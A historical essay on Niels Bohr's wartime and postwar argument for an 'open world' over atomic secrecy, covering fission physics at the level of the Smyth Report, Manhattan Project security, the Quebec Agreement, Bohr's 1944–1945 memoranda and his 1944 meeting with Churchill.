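# Niels Bohr's open world proposal and the case for openness over atomic secrecy

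## The bomb project and Bohr's place in it before 1944

Between 1944 and 1950, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued that secrecy about the atomic bomb would lead to an arms race and that openness between states could prevent one. He began a dispute over whether keeping a dangerous technology secret protects a country or starts the arms race it fears.

Bohr (1885–1962) won the Nobel Prize in 1922 for his work on the structure of the atom. He called his alternative to secrecy an open world, in which every country's social conditions, technical enterprises and military preparations would be open to the others. His case rested partly on the physics of uranium and partly on what he had seen of international science and of the Soviet Union. He developed this case only after the British told him about the bomb project in the autumn of 1943.

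### Fission and the active materials

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, which is little more than half as heavy, among the products. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split into two lighter nuclei, a process called fission. Bohr brought the news to the United States, landing in New York on 16 January 1939. Ten days later, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi presented it to a conference in Washington.

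Each fission releases energy and new neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The American physicist Henry Smyth explained what keeps this reaction going in the Smyth Report, the US government's official account of the bomb project, published in August 1945. Its second chapter (*Statement Of The Problem*, in the Nuclear Weapon Archive's copy) lists four possible fates for a neutron: it may escape from the uranium, be absorbed by a uranium nucleus without splitting it, be absorbed by an impurity, or cause a fission. The reaction grows only if the fissions yield more new neutrons than the other three processes lose. Neutrons escape through the surface, which for a sphere grows with the square of the radius, while fission happens throughout the volume, which grows with the cube. A larger sphere therefore loses a smaller share of its neutrons, and at the critical size gains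 and losses balance. In 1940 the usual guess for a bomb was between 1 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. Complete fission of one kilogram would release about as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT.

Uranium-235 is hard to obtain. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are forms of one element that differ in mass but behave alike chemically. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238, and only one atom in 140 is uranium-235. Bohr worked out in 1939 that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split. Uranium-238 mostly slows neutrons down or absorbs them, so a bomb-maker has to remove nearly all of it, which no chemical reaction can do. In 1940 nobody had separated the isotopes of any element on a large scale except hydrogen, whose heavy form weighs twice as much as the light one.

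Gaseous diffusion, one method of separating uranium isotopes, pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Molecular speed varies with the inverse square root of mass. The two kinds of molecule weigh 349 and 352 units, so each pass can raise the ratio of lighter to heavier molecules by a factor of at most √(352/349), or about 1.0043. Raising the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 to 90 per cent therefore takes more than 1,600 passes, even in an ideal plant.

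The other route uses plutonium. A uranium-238 nucleus that absorbs a neutron turns, after two radioactive decays, into plutonium-239, which Smyth rated as about equal in value to pure uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it. But the neutrons have to come from a working nuclear reactor, and the extraction plant has to handle highly radioactive fuel. Smyth warned that even a fairly small reactor might contain the equivalent of hundreds or thousands of grams of radium, at a time when hospitals worked with milligrams. Bohr called enriched uranium and plutonium "active materials", now known as fissile materials.

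Either route requires industry on a very large scale. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on the blog *Restricted Data* that in 1938 all the world's fission research would have fitted on a dinner table. Less than a decade later, the American effort stretched across the country. The K-25 diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was the largest factory under one roof in the world. At Hanford, in Washington State, engineers built the B Reactor, the first large reactor for making plutonium. In *Restricted Data* (2013), Wellerstein gives the peak workforce as about 125,000. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where physicists designed the bomb, accounted for a couple of thousand at most, less than a fiftieth of that workforce. Nearly all the rest built and ran the plants that made the active materials. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* puts the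 total at well over 600,000, counting everyone who came and went.

A government can hide a bomb design much more easily than a plant the size of K-25, which enriched uranium for the American project. Bohr later based his claim that international control was feasible on this fact. In a 1945 memorandum, which he reprinted in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), he wrote that the nature of the production effort would make control much easier, "provided only that the right of supervision is guaranteed". That condition matters because inspectors can learn much more about a large plant if they are allowed inside. By then, the American project had kept even most of its own workers from learning what its plants were for.

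### Secrecy under Groves

That project was the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the bomb. The Army Corps of Engineers took it over in 1942 and put it under General Leslie Groves. He compartmentalised the work, so people learned only what their own jobs required. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, they could discuss their work only with designated supervisors and needed Groves's permission to travel between sites.

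Scientists disliked this, and at Los Alamos they won a partial exemption. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held a weekly colloquium where the scientific staff could discuss the whole problem. Groves complained, and they agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Oak Ridge and at the project's Chicago laboratory, although Los Alamos needed both. Censors began reading private mail in December 1943. Prominent scientists travelled under false names, Oppenheimer as James Oberhelm and Bohr, after he joined, as Nicholas Baker.

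The project's security system kept the bomb secret from the American public far better than from the Soviet Union, which would soon become the system's main target. Few people knew of the project, even among senior US officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports, from the project's declassified official history, that security officers opened more than 1,500 leak investigations. Many of these may not have involved a damaging leak. The serious failure was at Los Alamos, where Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission, and Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, each passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union without knowing of the other.

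Secrecy also slowed the work. Oppenheimer recalled in The New York Review of Books in December 1964 that the early American effort had been a string of committees "so secret from one another that they could make little progress". He said they became a serious enterprise largely because of British conviction.

### The Quebec Agreement and three kinds of openness

British physicists, many of them refugees from Nazi Europe, had helped persuade the Americans that a bomb was possible. In 1942, with their own project under way, the Americans cut the exchange of information with Britain to very little. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, pressed to restore it. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, he told Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's chief adviser on the bomb, that unless the two countries worked together, either Germany or Russia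 could get the bomb first and use it for "international blackmail". Churchill named Russia alongside Germany even though Russia was an ally.

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. They agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. They also promised not to "communicate any information about Tube Alloys to third parties except by mutual consent". Tube Alloys was the British code name for the project. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would supervise the partnership. Scientists working on the same research in the two countries could exchange everything, but they could share knowledge about building and running the large plants only under arrangements the committee approved case by case.

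Under this agreement the Soviet Union, which was then doing much of the fighting against Germany, was a third party. Neither Roosevelt nor Churchill could properly tell Stalin that the project existed without the other's consent, so anyone who wanted Moscow told would have to persuade both men.

The promise covered "any information" and did not distinguish between three kinds of openness that are important in judging Bohr's proposal. *Political disclosure* means telling another government that a weapon or project exists and what one intends to do about it. An envoy from Roosevelt who told Stalin that America was building an atomic bomb, and wished to discuss its control after the war, would have made a political disclosure without handing over any technical drawings. *Technical disclosure* means releasing the scientific or engineering knowledge needed to build something. The Smyth Report,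 for example, told anyone who bought a copy how a chain reaction works and why plutonium is easier to separate than uranium-235. *Inspection access* means letting outsiders see plants, materials and military preparations so that they can check what is going on. In 1944, Bush and his colleague James Conant sketched an international body that would have unimpeded access to atomic laboratories, factories and military facilities everywhere. A government can grant one of these and refuse the others. For example, the United States published the Smyth Report but admitted no inspectors.

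People who knew Bohr well disagreed about which kind of openness he had wanted first. In a 1964 talk at Los Alamos, which Meade (2023) edited as *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Oppenheimer insisted that during the war "Bohr did not want to tell the world about anything" but wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to speak to Stalin. Sir Henry Dale, the wartime president of the Royal Society, recalled a broader proposal in a letter printed with The Times' obituary *Niels Bohr*. He described "an open offer to share the new knowledge with all mankind", on condition that nations bound themselves to give up secrecy about science. The two accounts are compatible if Dale meant the agreement Bohr ultimately sought and Oppenheimer meant the first step towards it.

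### Bohr's institute and his Soviet friends

Bohr had run a small international community for two decades before he thought of proposing one to governments. His Institute for Theoretical Physics, which opened in Copenhagen in 1921, drew young physicists from all over the world, and he worked to keep them moving between countries that had recently been at war. After Hitler came to power in 1933, Bohr used the institute to shelter physicists, many of them young and Jewish, until they could find posts elsewhere. He saw no point in seeking co-operation with the Nazi government, but his attitude toward the Soviet government was different.

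Bohr first visited the Soviet Union in 1934. The Ukrainian Week's *A hotbed of physicists* (2019) places him that May in Kharkiv, at a conference to which Lev Landau had invited him. Landau, a gifted theorist, had worked with Bohr around 1930 and regarded him as his mentor. During the trip Bohr told the newspaper *Izvestia* that science must have "a sense of community and co-operation" which might not be attainable in every field. In *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, Finn Aaserud, a historian who directed the Niels Bohr Archive, interprets this as implying that scientific co-operation should be a model for relations between states. Bohr certainly came to believe this, but his caveat about other fields makes the remark itself more guarded.

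A few months later the Soviet authorities refused to let Peter Kapitza leave the country after he went home for his summer holiday. Kapitza, a Russian physicist, had worked for thirteen years in Cambridge with Bohr's old teacher Ernest Rutherford. Rutherford asked Bohr to sign a joint appeal by European scientists. Bohr thought a collective protest might offend Moscow, and advised a personal appeal from one scientist whom the Russians respected. He made such an appeal himself in 1938, writing to Stalin after the secret police arrested Landau. Landau was released after a year, but Kapitza and Einstein had also intervened, so nobody can say how much Bohr's letter helped. Bohr continued to prefer private appeals to leaders, and would approach Roosevelt and Churchill in the same way. He also remained friends with Kapitza, and a letter from Kapitza in 1944 would do Bohr harm in London and Washington.

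Bohr was not naive about the Soviet state. He returned to the Soviet Union in 1937, as Vizgin, Grigor'yan and colleagues (1987) note in *Symposium "Niels Bohr and science of the XX century"*, and he corresponded with most of the leading Soviet physicists. In 1937 and 1938 the police wrecked the Kharkiv institute that had hosted him. They shot five of its physicists and jailed its founding director for inviting foreign scientists. Oppenheimer thought these connections were why Bohr felt certain that, as things then stood, the wartime alliance would not survive the peace.

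### From Copenhagen to London

Bohr understood early that a uranium bomb was possible in principle. In an unsent draft letter to the German physicist Werner Heisenberg, which Rollins College reproduces as *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956*, he recalled describing what such a bomb would do in a public lecture in Birmingham in June 1939. He had added that the technical preparations were so large that nobody could say how soon anyone would overcome them. The same draft describes Heisenberg's visit to occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, which left Bohr with the impression that Germany was working hard on atomic weapons. The Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting* urges caution with these papers, which are all drafts or notes written sixteen or more years after the meeting. His actions at the time are better evidence of what he expected. Early in 1943 the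 British secretly invited him to work with them, and he declined because he did not believe that anyone could build a bomb before the war ended. According to Oppenheimer, he also felt responsible for his institute and the people who depended on him.

Bohr, whose mother came from a Jewish family, escaped to Sweden in a small boat in late September 1943, as the Germans prepared to round up Denmark's Jews. Three weeks later the British flew him out in the bomb bay of an unarmed Mosquito. The flying helmet did not fit his head, and he passed out from lack of oxygen on the way.

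In London the physicist James Chadwick told Bohr about the separation plants, the reactors and the laboratory in New Mexico. Oppenheimer wrote that they seemed "completely fantastic" to Bohr. Bohr had identified uranium-235 as the isotope that mattered, but he had known nothing about any of this work. He had been right about the physics and the size of the job, but had not expected a country to take it on in the middle of a war. Now he was convinced that a bomb might be ready within months. He also inferred that what took such an immense effort in 1943 would be within reach of other nations in ten or twenty years.

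Bohr joined the British team, and in London he began talking with Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, about what would follow the war. When he went on to the United States late in 1943, his public reason, by Oppenheimer's account, was to promote postwar scientific co-operation, and his secret one was to help build the bomb and strengthen Britain's position in the project. With Anderson's blessing, he also went, "most secretly of all", to persuade the British and American governments to talk to the Russians.

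## Bohr's argument in the memoranda of 1944 and 1945

Bohr made his case for talking to the Russians in two memoranda. He wrote the main one, dated 3 July 1944, for Roosevelt, and added a supplement on 24 March 1945. Neither became public until 1950, when Bohr printed long extracts in his Open Letter to the United Nations. He left out his 1944 survey of the science, which was public knowledge by then, and some remarks from 1945 that he thought no longer of interest. He was campaigning for openness again when he chose the extracts, so he may have favoured the passages that seemed most convincing in 1950.

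The extracts are hard going. Bohr wrote long, heavily qualified sentences, and Oppenheimer observed in The New York Review of Books that even wise men could fail to know what he was talking about. Without the diplomatic phrasing, the argument has five steps:

1. Any lead in making atomic bombs is temporary, because making them will get easier.
2. Once the lead has gone, states that arm in secret will threaten one another indefinitely.
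3. The usual kinds of agreement between governments cannot prevent this.
4. Effective control therefore requires openness about industry and military preparations.
5. States will grant that openness only in return for a guarantee of their security.

Bohr concluded that the United States and Britain should raise the matter with their allies before the bomb was ready. He wrote that the allies might face "grave causes of disagreement" after victory because they differed over social and economic problems. He did not name the Soviet Union in the extracts, but in the lecture that Meade edited, Oppenheimer called it "overwhelmingly clear" that Bohr had Russia in mind. The phrase "open world" first occurs in a memorandum of 1948, although the idea is already present in the wartime extracts.

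### Why the lead would not last

Bohr's main evidence was the Manhattan Project itself. In May 1944 he wrote to Churchill that physicists all over the world already knew the principles behind the bomb (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*, 1944). He added that the project, though immense, had taken much less effort than anyone might have expected. Its staff also kept finding easier ways to produce the active materials and to intensify their effects. Bohr repeated these last points to Roosevelt in July in nearly the same words. In mentioning intensified effects, he was probably hinting at thermonuclear weapons, in which a fission bomb sets off the fusion of hydrogen. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr referred discreetly to that possibility when he wrote to both leaders.

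By March 1945 Bohr had grown bolder and thought that simpler methods of making bombs would probably arrive "within the very near future". These methods, he thought, might put enormous destructive power within reach of any nation with great industrial resources. Looking back in 1964, Oppenheimer thought Bohr had expected bomb-making to become easier than it did. If so, Bohr was wrong about how many countries would soon join the arms race, but still right that the United States would not stay alone. His mistake would matter less than it seems to, because an arms race needs only one capable rival, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

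Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, gave the new president, Harry Truman, a similar forecast on 25 April 1945. Stimson (1945), in *Stimson Memo of Discussion with Truman*, wrote that smaller nations or even groups would probably be able to build the weapon one day, though he thought only one nation was likely to start production within the next few years. Bohr's memoranda may have influenced this view. According to Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush passed them to Stimson after Roosevelt died on 12 April.

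### Why secrecy made the danger permanent

Bohr told Roosevelt that without timely agreement on control, even a very large lead might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". The lead would benefit the United States only while it lasted, perhaps a few years. After that, Americans would live under the threat of other countries' bombs for as long as such bombs existed.

Bohr wanted to prevent a competition "prepared in secrecy". He did not spell out why secrecy made it worse, but the reasoning can be inferred. A government that cannot see into a rival's factories has to guess what they are making. It prepares for the worst because guessing too low may lose it a war, while guessing too high only wastes money. The rival does the same, and each may end up building bombs that neither would have wanted had both known the facts. Secrecy also makes surprise attack possible. Stimson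 warned Truman that a nation could build the weapon in secret, use it suddenly, and might conquer a much larger country within days.

Bohr's argument also depends on there being no good defence against the bomb. If there were one, a rival's arsenal would not be a perpetual menace. Bohr left this assumption unstated, but a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, made it explicit in the *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (June 1945). The committee wrote that science had often been able to protect people against the new weapons it gave to an aggressor, but that it could not promise such protection against nuclear weapons, and that only the political organisation of the world could provide it.

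### What control would require

Bohr wrote that "no kind of customary measures" would be enough. He did not say which measures he meant, but the arms treaties of the 1920s illustrate the difficulty. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which take years to build and which foreign observers can count in harbour. The active material for a bomb weighs only kilograms, and nobody outside the plant can see how much there is, so other governments would have to trust a government that promised not to make any.

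Bohr therefore asked for more openness than any government had ever granted. In 1944 he wanted concessions on the exchange of information and on industrial efforts, "including military preparations". In 1945 he went further, arguing that everyone would need access to full information about scientific discoveries and that every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, would have to be open to international control.

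Bohr did not explain why he included every major enterprise rather than only the atomic ones, but the Manhattan Project suggests a reason. It hid the purpose of its plants even from most of the people inside them. Inspectors who could visit only declared plants would miss any that a government had disguised as, say, a chemical works. To be sure that a country had no secret atomic plant, they would need the right to enter any large plant and find out what it was.

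Oppenheimer, who heard Bohr explain this in person, said that Bohr made openness "quite absolute" but left room for privacy. Individuals would keep their rights, and governments would keep what Oppenheimer called the "quiet processes" of management. In principle, anything that might threaten the security of the world had to be open.

A country that agreed to this would show its factories and army to possible enemies. The access that proves a country is keeping its promises may also help an attacker choose targets, a problem called the transparency-security trade-off. Bohr recognized this, and wrote that such concessions would be hardly conceivable unless all partners received, at the same time, a "compensating guarantee of common security". Each state would give up the protection of secrecy in exchange for safety from everyone else's secret weapons.

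### How the need for control might create trust

So far the argument seems circular. Bohr thought that nations could avoid a competition only through a universal agreement "in true confidence", but he expected the allies to lose confidence in one another once the war was over. If they had to trust one another before they could agree on control, they would never begin.

Bohr replied that the bomb gave the allies a reason to build the trust they lacked. He wrote that completing the project would make a new approach to international relations necessary, but should also make one easier, because mutual confidence had become so urgent. This idea was central to his thinking from the start. Aaserud quotes an almost identical sentence from Bohr's letter to Sir John Anderson early in 1944, after his first weeks at Los Alamos. Unlike a border dispute, in which one country gains what the other loses,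 an atomic arms race would endanger all the allies at once, so each had a stake in the others feeling safe.

In the 1945 memorandum Bohr added that because the problem of atomic energy was new, the allies had no history of quarrelling over it and might approach it without prejudice, despite their old grievances about other matters. An understanding on it might then help them settle disputes in which history had divided them. He also expected openness to have effects well beyond arms control. He thought people who could learn freely how others lived would be more likely to respect them, and he doubted that goodwill between nations could last without such knowledge.

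According to Oppenheimer, Bohr once jokingly called his proposal "another experimental arrangement". The joke refers to his interpretation of quantum physics, in which the behaviour an atomic object shows depends on the apparatus used to observe it. By analogy, nobody could tell from Stalin's past conduct alone whether he would co-operate, because that might depend on how and when he was asked. The analogy describes Bohr's hope well but is not evidence that the hope was justified. Oppenheimer, who sympathised with him, knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope on that score".

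Shared fear of an atomic war can also lead two governments to each conclude that they need more bombs to deter one. Bohr had described this outcome when he warned about competition, so he needed some reason to expect that fear would lead to agreement instead. He relied on negotiations showing who was sincere and on the offer coming early enough.

### Concessions as a test of sincerity

Bohr wrote that none of the allies could be sure of the others' intentions until they discussed what each was prepared to concede for the sake of control. A government's offer to let foreigners into its factories is better evidence of peaceful intentions than a speech, which any government can make. A government that plans to build bombs in secret has a great deal to lose by admitting them, while one with no such plan has less to lose. Economists now call such an offer a costly signal, meaning an act by which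 someone who is only pretending would lose too much.

If the Soviet Union had offered to open its factories and then done so, the Americans would have learned a lot, but they would have learned much less from a refusal. Stalin might have refused because he wanted a bomb, but he might also have wanted to hide prison camps or how badly the war had weakened his country. Bohr knew that openness would be harder for the Soviet government than for others, and Oppenheimer recalled him thinking that it would be "very hard for them". A refusal reveals less about whether a state plans to build a bomb when openness would be hard for that state even without such plans.

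The two sides would also have made very different concessions. The Americans would have given up a lead in one technology, and the Russians the secrecy on which their system of government rested. Bohr offered no way to compare these concessions, and each side could easily have thought its own was greater.

### Why he thought supervision could work

Bohr had told Roosevelt little about how inspectors could do their job. He addressed the question in the 1945 supplement, pointing to the special effort needed to make the active materials and the "peculiar conditions" under which they explode.

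The effort was hard to overlook. In October 1945, the Timaru Herald's *Control of Atomic Energy* (1945) reported Bohr as saying that the United States could produce three kilograms of the special uranium a day, "but you never saw the like of the plants required to do so". When he referred to peculiar conditions, he was presumably thinking of critical size, below which even pure uranium-235 cannot explode. An international body could therefore allow countries to use atomic energy in industry if it stopped them from bringing enough active material together in an explosive state, which is the task Bohr gave it.

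This part of the argument is in tension with his claim that the American lead would be short. Bohr expected the lead to vanish because production would become simpler, but simpler production could also mean smaller plants, which are easier to hide. He tried to answer this objection by saying that the effort would keep its special character "irrespective of technical refinements". Both claims can be true if the plants become cheap enough for other countries to build but stay large enough for inspectors to find. This was a reasonable assumption for the diffusion plants and reactors of the 1940s. It became less reasonable when engineers developed gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium in much smaller buildings with a small fraction of the electricity.

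### The argument from timing

Bohr thought the middle of a world war was the best time to make such a proposal, though he admitted to Roosevelt that it might seem a bad one. The allies still needed one another, their governments were all promising to co-operate after the war, and the United States and Britain were ahead. They might lose this opportunity if they waited for the war to develop further and for "the final completion of the new weapon".

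Bohr made his fullest case for an early offer in March 1945, less than four months before the first test. He argued that an early offer would come "in a spirit of friendly advice", while a late one, especially if competing efforts had reached an advanced stage, might look like "an attempt at coercion in which no great nation can be expected to acquiesce".

The same offer could have looked different to Stalin before and after the bomb was used. If an American envoy had told him in 1944 that a terrible weapon might soon be possible and that the allies should agree on how to control it, he could have treated this as one ally consulting another. If the envoy had come a year later, after the United States had destroyed a city with the weapon, the proposal that the Soviet Union should open its factories and build no bombs of its own would have come from the only country that had any. Stalin could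 hardly have accepted without seeming to give in to a threat. By then he might also have had his own bomb programme to protect, with staff and plants.

As Aaserud explains, Bohr wanted the Americans and British to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, because keeping silent would destroy Soviet confidence in them by the end of the war. He did not know that Soviet agents were already reporting from inside the project. Their reports strengthened his argument, because telling Stalin would have given away less than opponents of disclosure feared, and not telling him showed him that his allies were keeping a secret from him.

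Bohr kept the first step as small as he could. He wrote in 1945 that in the preliminary talks, governments would only need to ask what each partner's attitude would be if the known possibilities of physics were realized on a scale that called for exceptional action. Physicists everywhere knew those possibilities in outline, so an envoy could ask the question hypothetically, without mentioning any project.

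Bohr thought an understanding "could hardly fail to result" once the partners had had time to consider the consequences of refusing and see the advantages of joining. This is in tension with his warning about coercion. One consequence of refusing could be having to face an atomic power without a bomb of one's own, so even the early offer contained some threat. But Bohr's argument depends only on the weaker claim that the threat would be smaller and less humiliating before the bomb existed, which is plausible.

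The last part of Bohr's timetable concerned the public. He hoped people would learn of the bomb's power at the same moment as they learned that the science behind it had helped to found a lasting co-operation between nations. Instead they heard about Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, with no agreement in place. Five days later The Times of London printed an article under Bohr's name. According to Aaserud, it contained the essence of his views but did not reveal his diplomatic efforts. He had urged those views on two governments while the bomb was still unfinished. By his own reasoning, the best moment to approach Moscow had already passed. He kept the memoranda private for nearly five more years and largely stayed out of the public debate, because he did not want to intervene while negotiations at the United Nations might still succeed.

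### What Bohr proposed to disclose

Bohr's proposals involve all three kinds of openness: political disclosure, technical disclosure and inspection access. He did not want them all at once, and the table follows the order that the memoranda and Oppenheimer's account imply.

| Proposal | Kind of openness | When |
|---|---|---|
| Let scientists sound out colleagues in other countries | Political disclosure at most | Before official talks |
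| Ask each ally what it would do if known physics led to a new danger | Less than political disclosure, since nobody mentions a project | First official talks |
| Tell the Soviet government that the bomb exists or is coming | Political disclosure | Before any use of the bomb |
| Discuss what each power would concede for the sake of control | Political disclosure | Negotiations |
| Tell the public about the bomb and the agreement together | Political disclosure, to everyone | Once governments agree |
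| Give all countries full information about scientific discoveries | Technical disclosure | Under the agreement |
| Let all countries share in the industrial use of atomic energy | Technical disclosure, with safeguards | Under the agreement |
| Open every major industrial and military enterprise to international control | Inspection access | Under the agreement |

Bohr proposed only political steps before the agreement. He did not propose giving bomb designs to the Soviet Union, or to anyone else, to win its trust. He left out the technical details even when he wrote to Churchill, who was entitled to know everything. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), Roosevelt and Churchill nevertheless rejected a suggestion "that the world should be informed". Oppenheimer pointed out that Bohr had never made this suggestion.

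If governments had carried out the whole plan, however, bomb designs could hardly have stayed secret. International officials would have been free to enter every military laboratory, and scientists would have published whatever they discovered. Bohr could accept this because his system of control relied on inspectors watching the active material rather than on keeping designs secret. Even a country with a perfect design could not build a bomb without that material.

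### Scientists as a channel between governments

Governments might hesitate to make even a hypothetical enquiry, so Bohr suggested to Roosevelt that personal connections between scientists of different countries might provide "preliminary and non-committal contact". A physicist could ask an old friend a careful question without committing his government to anything, and if the answer was discouraging, both governments could act as if nobody had asked. Bohr was well placed to do this because he had Soviet friends. After meeting Roosevelt in August 1944, he sent a further note. According to Oppenheimer, Bohr wrote in it that statesmen must decide and act, but that scientists who had known and trusted one another could perhaps help to prepare the ground. In 1945 he proposed a larger role for scientists, who would advise their governments during the talks and help to design the controls. A standing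 committee of experts would follow new discoveries and recommend changes.

Oppenheimer thought that the note to Roosevelt "may have had unhappy consequences". To someone worried about leaks, a physicist who knew the secret and offered to talk to his Russian friends was a danger to the project. The idea was also weak because Soviet physicists could not speak freely to foreigners, as Bohr knew from the cases of Kapitza and Landau. Stalin's officials would have had to approve any reply they sent. The physicists could still have carried a message to Stalin, but their friendship with Bohr would have been poor evidence of Stalin's intentions.

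### Gaps in the proposal

Bohr's extracts contain no plan for carrying out an agreement in stages, no procedure for inspection, and no explanation of the guarantee that was supposed to make openness acceptable. But he was trying to persuade two leaders to begin a conversation, not drafting a treaty, and he wrote repeatedly that only statesmen could judge what was politically possible. Negotiators would normally fill some of these gaps, but others affect whether the conversation could have succeeded at all.

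One difficulty is the order of steps, because whichever side moves first takes the greater risk. If the Americans had first published how their reactors worked and the Soviet Union had then refused to admit inspectors, the Americans could not have taken the knowledge back. If the Soviet Union had admitted inspectors first, the Americans would still have had the bomb and would also have known where the most important Soviet factories were. Bohr wanted the concessions and the guarantee to come "at the same time", but a government can hand over a document in an afternoon, while inspectors may need years to survey a country the size of the Soviet Union. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the American plan for international control, has a section on this transition.

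Bohr left the details of inspection to scientists and engineers whom the governments would appoint. He did not discuss whether inspectors could arrive unannounced, how they would search for undeclared plants, or how quickly they had to find one for the warning to be useful. Leaving these matters to experts was sensible, but he had already told his readers that the nature of the plants and materials "should ensure" efficient control, as long as inspectors had the right of supervision. He could not really have known this before anyone had worked out what the inspectors would do.

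The guarantee is the most serious gap, because Bohr thought that states would refuse openness without it. He may have meant that openness was the guarantee, since everyone would be safe once they could see that nobody was preparing an attack. He came close to this in 1950, when he wrote that only full mutual openness could guarantee common security. But then no state would have a reason to go first, because each would want the guarantee before opening up and would get it only after all of them had done so. Alternatively, he may have meant that the other powers would act together against any state that broke the rules. He did expect "loyal co-operation" in enforcing the controls, and he wanted an international security organisation to oversee them. But that organisation would have needed the power to make the United States or the Soviet Union stop making bombs, and he did not say how it could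 do so without a war.

He also said little about what would happen if the Soviet Union refused. In 1944 he was convinced that it would welcome the approach. He did not answer the question directly until 1948, when he wrote that a state that rejected openness would be confessing a lack of confidence in its own cause. This assumes that the state would be embarrassed by refusing, or at least that others would make it suffer for it, but a government that controls its newspapers can present a refusal to its own people however it likes.

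When a Soviet physics journal published the Open Letter in Russian for the first time, Suvorov (1985), in *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*, praised Bohr's motives but called the open world a naive dream. He argued that openness was incompatible with capitalism, which relied on industrial secrets even for peacetime goods, and that only the socialist countries could achieve it among themselves. He then quoted Bohr's remark about states that lack confidence in their own cause and replied that the Soviet people had no such doubts. Suvorov was writing under censorship four decades after the wartime memoranda, so his article is not evidence of how Stalin would have answered Roosevelt in 1944. But it does show that Bohr's whole argument could be used against the West as part of an official Soviet line, without conceding that the Soviet Union had anything to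 be embarrassed about.

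## How Roosevelt and Churchill received the proposal, 1944–1945

Only Roosevelt and Churchill could authorise an approach to Stalin. Bohr, a refugee working as a consultant to the British team, had no official position from which to advise either. He reached both leaders through well-placed friends, and for a few months in 1944 this seemed to be working.

### Bohr's sponsors

Sir John Anderson, the Chancellor of the Exchequer and minister in charge of Tube Alloys, liked Bohr's ideas. So did Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington. According to Aaserud, neither thought it a good moment to back Bohr officially, but they advised him privately and agreed that he could talk to Felix Frankfurter, a US Supreme Court justice who knew Bohr and was a close adviser to Roosevelt. Frankfurter had already heard about the bomb project in general terms, although he had not been cleared to know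 about it.

Early in 1944 Frankfurter talked to Roosevelt and came away believing that Bohr's ideas had impressed the president. Frankfurter encouraged Bohr to tell Churchill that Roosevelt wanted to discuss the postwar situation with him on this basis. Bohr returned to London in April with this message, which he had heard from Frankfurter rather than from Roosevelt.

It is hard to say how much of the message was Roosevelt's, because the evidence for his interest comes from Frankfurter and Roosevelt later told the story differently. According to Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Roosevelt said at the White House on 22 September that Frankfurter had called a few weeks earlier, very worried about the future of the project. Roosevelt had apparently professed not to know what Frankfurter was talking about. He may have meant a later visit, or he may have been distancing himself from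 a breach of security. Kimball (2007), in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*, recalls Eleanor Roosevelt's warning that her husband left visitors thinking, often mistakenly, that he had agreed with them.

### Kapitza's invitation

In London, the first secretary of the Soviet embassy told Bohr about a letter from Peter Kapitza, the physicist whom the Soviet authorities had kept from returning to Cambridge. Kapitza had heard of Bohr's escape to Sweden and invited him to Russia. He wrote that things had been hard but they could work again now, and that Bohr would be among colleagues. Kapitza's son later told the American broadcaster WGBH that the letter had come late through diplomatic channels, and that Bohr received it with the full knowledge of the British, about a week before he met Churchill.

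Bohr and the British secret service agreed that the letter might be a veiled invitation to join a Soviet bomb project. Together they wrote a reply in which Bohr explained his travels as preparation for scientific co-operation after the war and regretted that he could not come for the time being.

Bohr handled the letter as a security officer would have wished, but it still damaged him. He concluded from it that the Russians were interested in practical nuclear problems, and saw this as one more reason to talk to them soon. People guarding the secret saw that Bohr, who wanted to tell Moscow about the bomb, was already corresponding with a physicist there.

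### The meeting with Churchill

Bohr needed the help of several influential people to get an appointment with Churchill, including Sir Henry Dale and Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. Dale was not hopeful, and warned Cherwell that Bohr's "mild, philosophical vagueness of expression, and his inarticulate whisper" might prevent a preoccupied prime minister from understanding him.

Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings. Oppenheimer wrote in The New York Review of Books that Cherwell had done nothing to prepare Churchill, and that the two men bickered while Bohr could hardly get a word in. According to Kimball, Churchill told Bohr that the new bomb would just be bigger than existing ones and involved "no difference in the principles of war".

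If Churchill was right that the atomic bomb was just a bigger bomb, the rest of Bohr's argument failed, because no government would open its factories to foreigners over a somewhat larger explosive. But Churchill did not treat it as just a bigger bomb when he bargained over it with Roosevelt, so he may have said this mainly to end the conversation.

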